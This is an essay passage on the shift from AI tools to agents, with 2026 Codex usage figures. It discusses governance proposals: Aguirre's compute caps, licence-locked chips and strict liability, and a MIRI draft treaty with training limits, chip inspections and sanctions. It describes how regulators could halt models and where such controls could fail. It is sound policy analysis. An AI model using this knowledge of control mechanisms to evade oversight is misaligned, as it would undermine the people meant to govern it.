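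The change has gone much further in some places than in others. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, compared three groups of people who use ChatGPT or Codex, over four weeks ending in June 2026:

| Group | Share who used Codex | Codex's share of the text the two products wrote |
|---|---|---|
| People with personal accounts | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| People at outside organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
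| OpenAI's own staff | Almost all | 99.8% |

The last column exaggerates the shift, because an agent writes far more for each request than a chatbot does. OpenAI's staff are also unusual, since they know the product well and can use it as much as they like. The labels also overlap, because a chatbot that runs code and searches the web is already partly an agent. In one week in June, ChatGPT used an outside program in 21.9% of its turns, compared with 60.3% for Codex.

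Branwen made his forecast in 2016, when almost nobody was using a general-purpose AI system of either kind, and it has held up best. Agents have taken over most where access is cheap and employers encourage their use. But he gave no dates, and more than 99% of people with personal accounts had not used Codex in the month Johnston and colleagues examined. Early growth has also been mainly in programming, where people can test the results fairly easily. In February 2026, software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions agents took through Anthropic's developer interface, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. About 73% of the actions appeared to involve a person in some way. Economic pressure has therefore not yet removed people from most of this work, and it is too early to say how strong that pressure will be in fields where mistakes are harder to detect.

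Drexler's forecast is harder to judge. Companies now use one broad model for almost everything instead of the narrow services he predicted, but much of today's agent use consists of limited tasks. Johnston and colleagues found that people mostly ask Codex for specific pieces of work, such as fixing a bug or drafting a document. In early 2026, Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds at a stretch. The tasks are getting longer, though, which weakens Drexler's case that services are safe. In the first half of the year, the share of individual Codex users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold.

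### Keeping tools by law

If the market favours agents, governments could still restrict them. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed this in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He thinks the worst dangers come from systems that combine high autonomy, great generality and very high ability. He argues that governments should forbid or tightly control these systems and allow those that lack at least one of the three properties.

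*Engineering the future*, a chapter of Keep The Future Human, lists what this would still permit: narrow systems with superhuman ability, general systems that only answer questions, and combinations of AI and ordinary software that people can monitor. Biologists and chemists would get powerful tools and go on doing the research themselves. Aguirre accepts that cures would take longer, which he calls a real cost, but he argues that people can wait to build more powerful systems until somebody knows how to make them safe.

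Aguirre would enforce the limits mainly by controlling computing power. Training the most capable models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies make. He suggests initial caps of 10²⁷ arithmetic operations for building a model and 10²⁰ operations a second for running it, roughly what 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can do. Chips could contain a lock that needs a new licence after a certain amount of work, so a regulator could stop a model by withholding the licence. The makers of systems with all three dangerous properties would be liable for any harm, even if nobody could show they had been careless. Makers who could show that their system was weak, narrow or passive would face the ordinary liability rules.

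The main difficulty is that a limit on computing power applies equally to tools and agents, because the same model on the same chips is passive until somebody adds the loop. Aguirre acknowledges that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. The liability rules work better here, because a company that expects to be held responsible for whatever its customers build has a reason to control what they connect to its model. But courts act after the harm, which would be little use against a disaster on the scale Aguirre fears.

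*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's ceiling. Developers would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations to a new international agency in advance, and could carry out smaller ones freely. The agency's council could make exceptions by a two-thirds vote for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. AlphaFold is the sort of narrow system that might qualify, but it might not need an exception, because by Aguirre's figures it took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4, the model behind an early version of ChatGPT.

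The treaty would require countries to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared sites, which inspectors could visit. Even at full speed, 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so small undeclared groups could not easily break the training limit. MIRI's *Summary* of a similar agreement lists sanctions and asset restrictions for countries that ignored the ban. If those failed, the agreement would recognise a right to carry out narrow cyber and military operations against the facilities.

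MIRI worries about even a medical exception to its proposed ban. *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* describes a hypothetical project in which a weak AI reads medical papers and translates only the medical facts into a special-purpose language. Developers would then train a new AI on those facts alone, so that it would learn medicine and as little as possible about anything else. MIRI can't rule out that such a project would be "merely extremely dangerous" instead of almost certainly fatal.

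The leading powers would have to agree to the treaty and believe that the others were complying, and there is no sign yet of the political will for this. Better training methods would also keep reducing the computation needed for a given level of ability, so the agency would have to lower its limits repeatedly. And narrow systems may deliver much less than people hope. AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure, but somebody still has to use that to develop a drug, test it on patients and build the factory. General-purpose agents might help with all of those steps.

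Both proposals would ensure AI systems remain tools partly by keeping them well short of superintelligence. Aguirre considers tools manageable if they stay about as powerful as the best systems of 2025. The draft treaty sets its limits by number of operations, regardless of training method, so without a special exception it would forbid a very large Predictor that never received a reward, as well as an agent of the same size.
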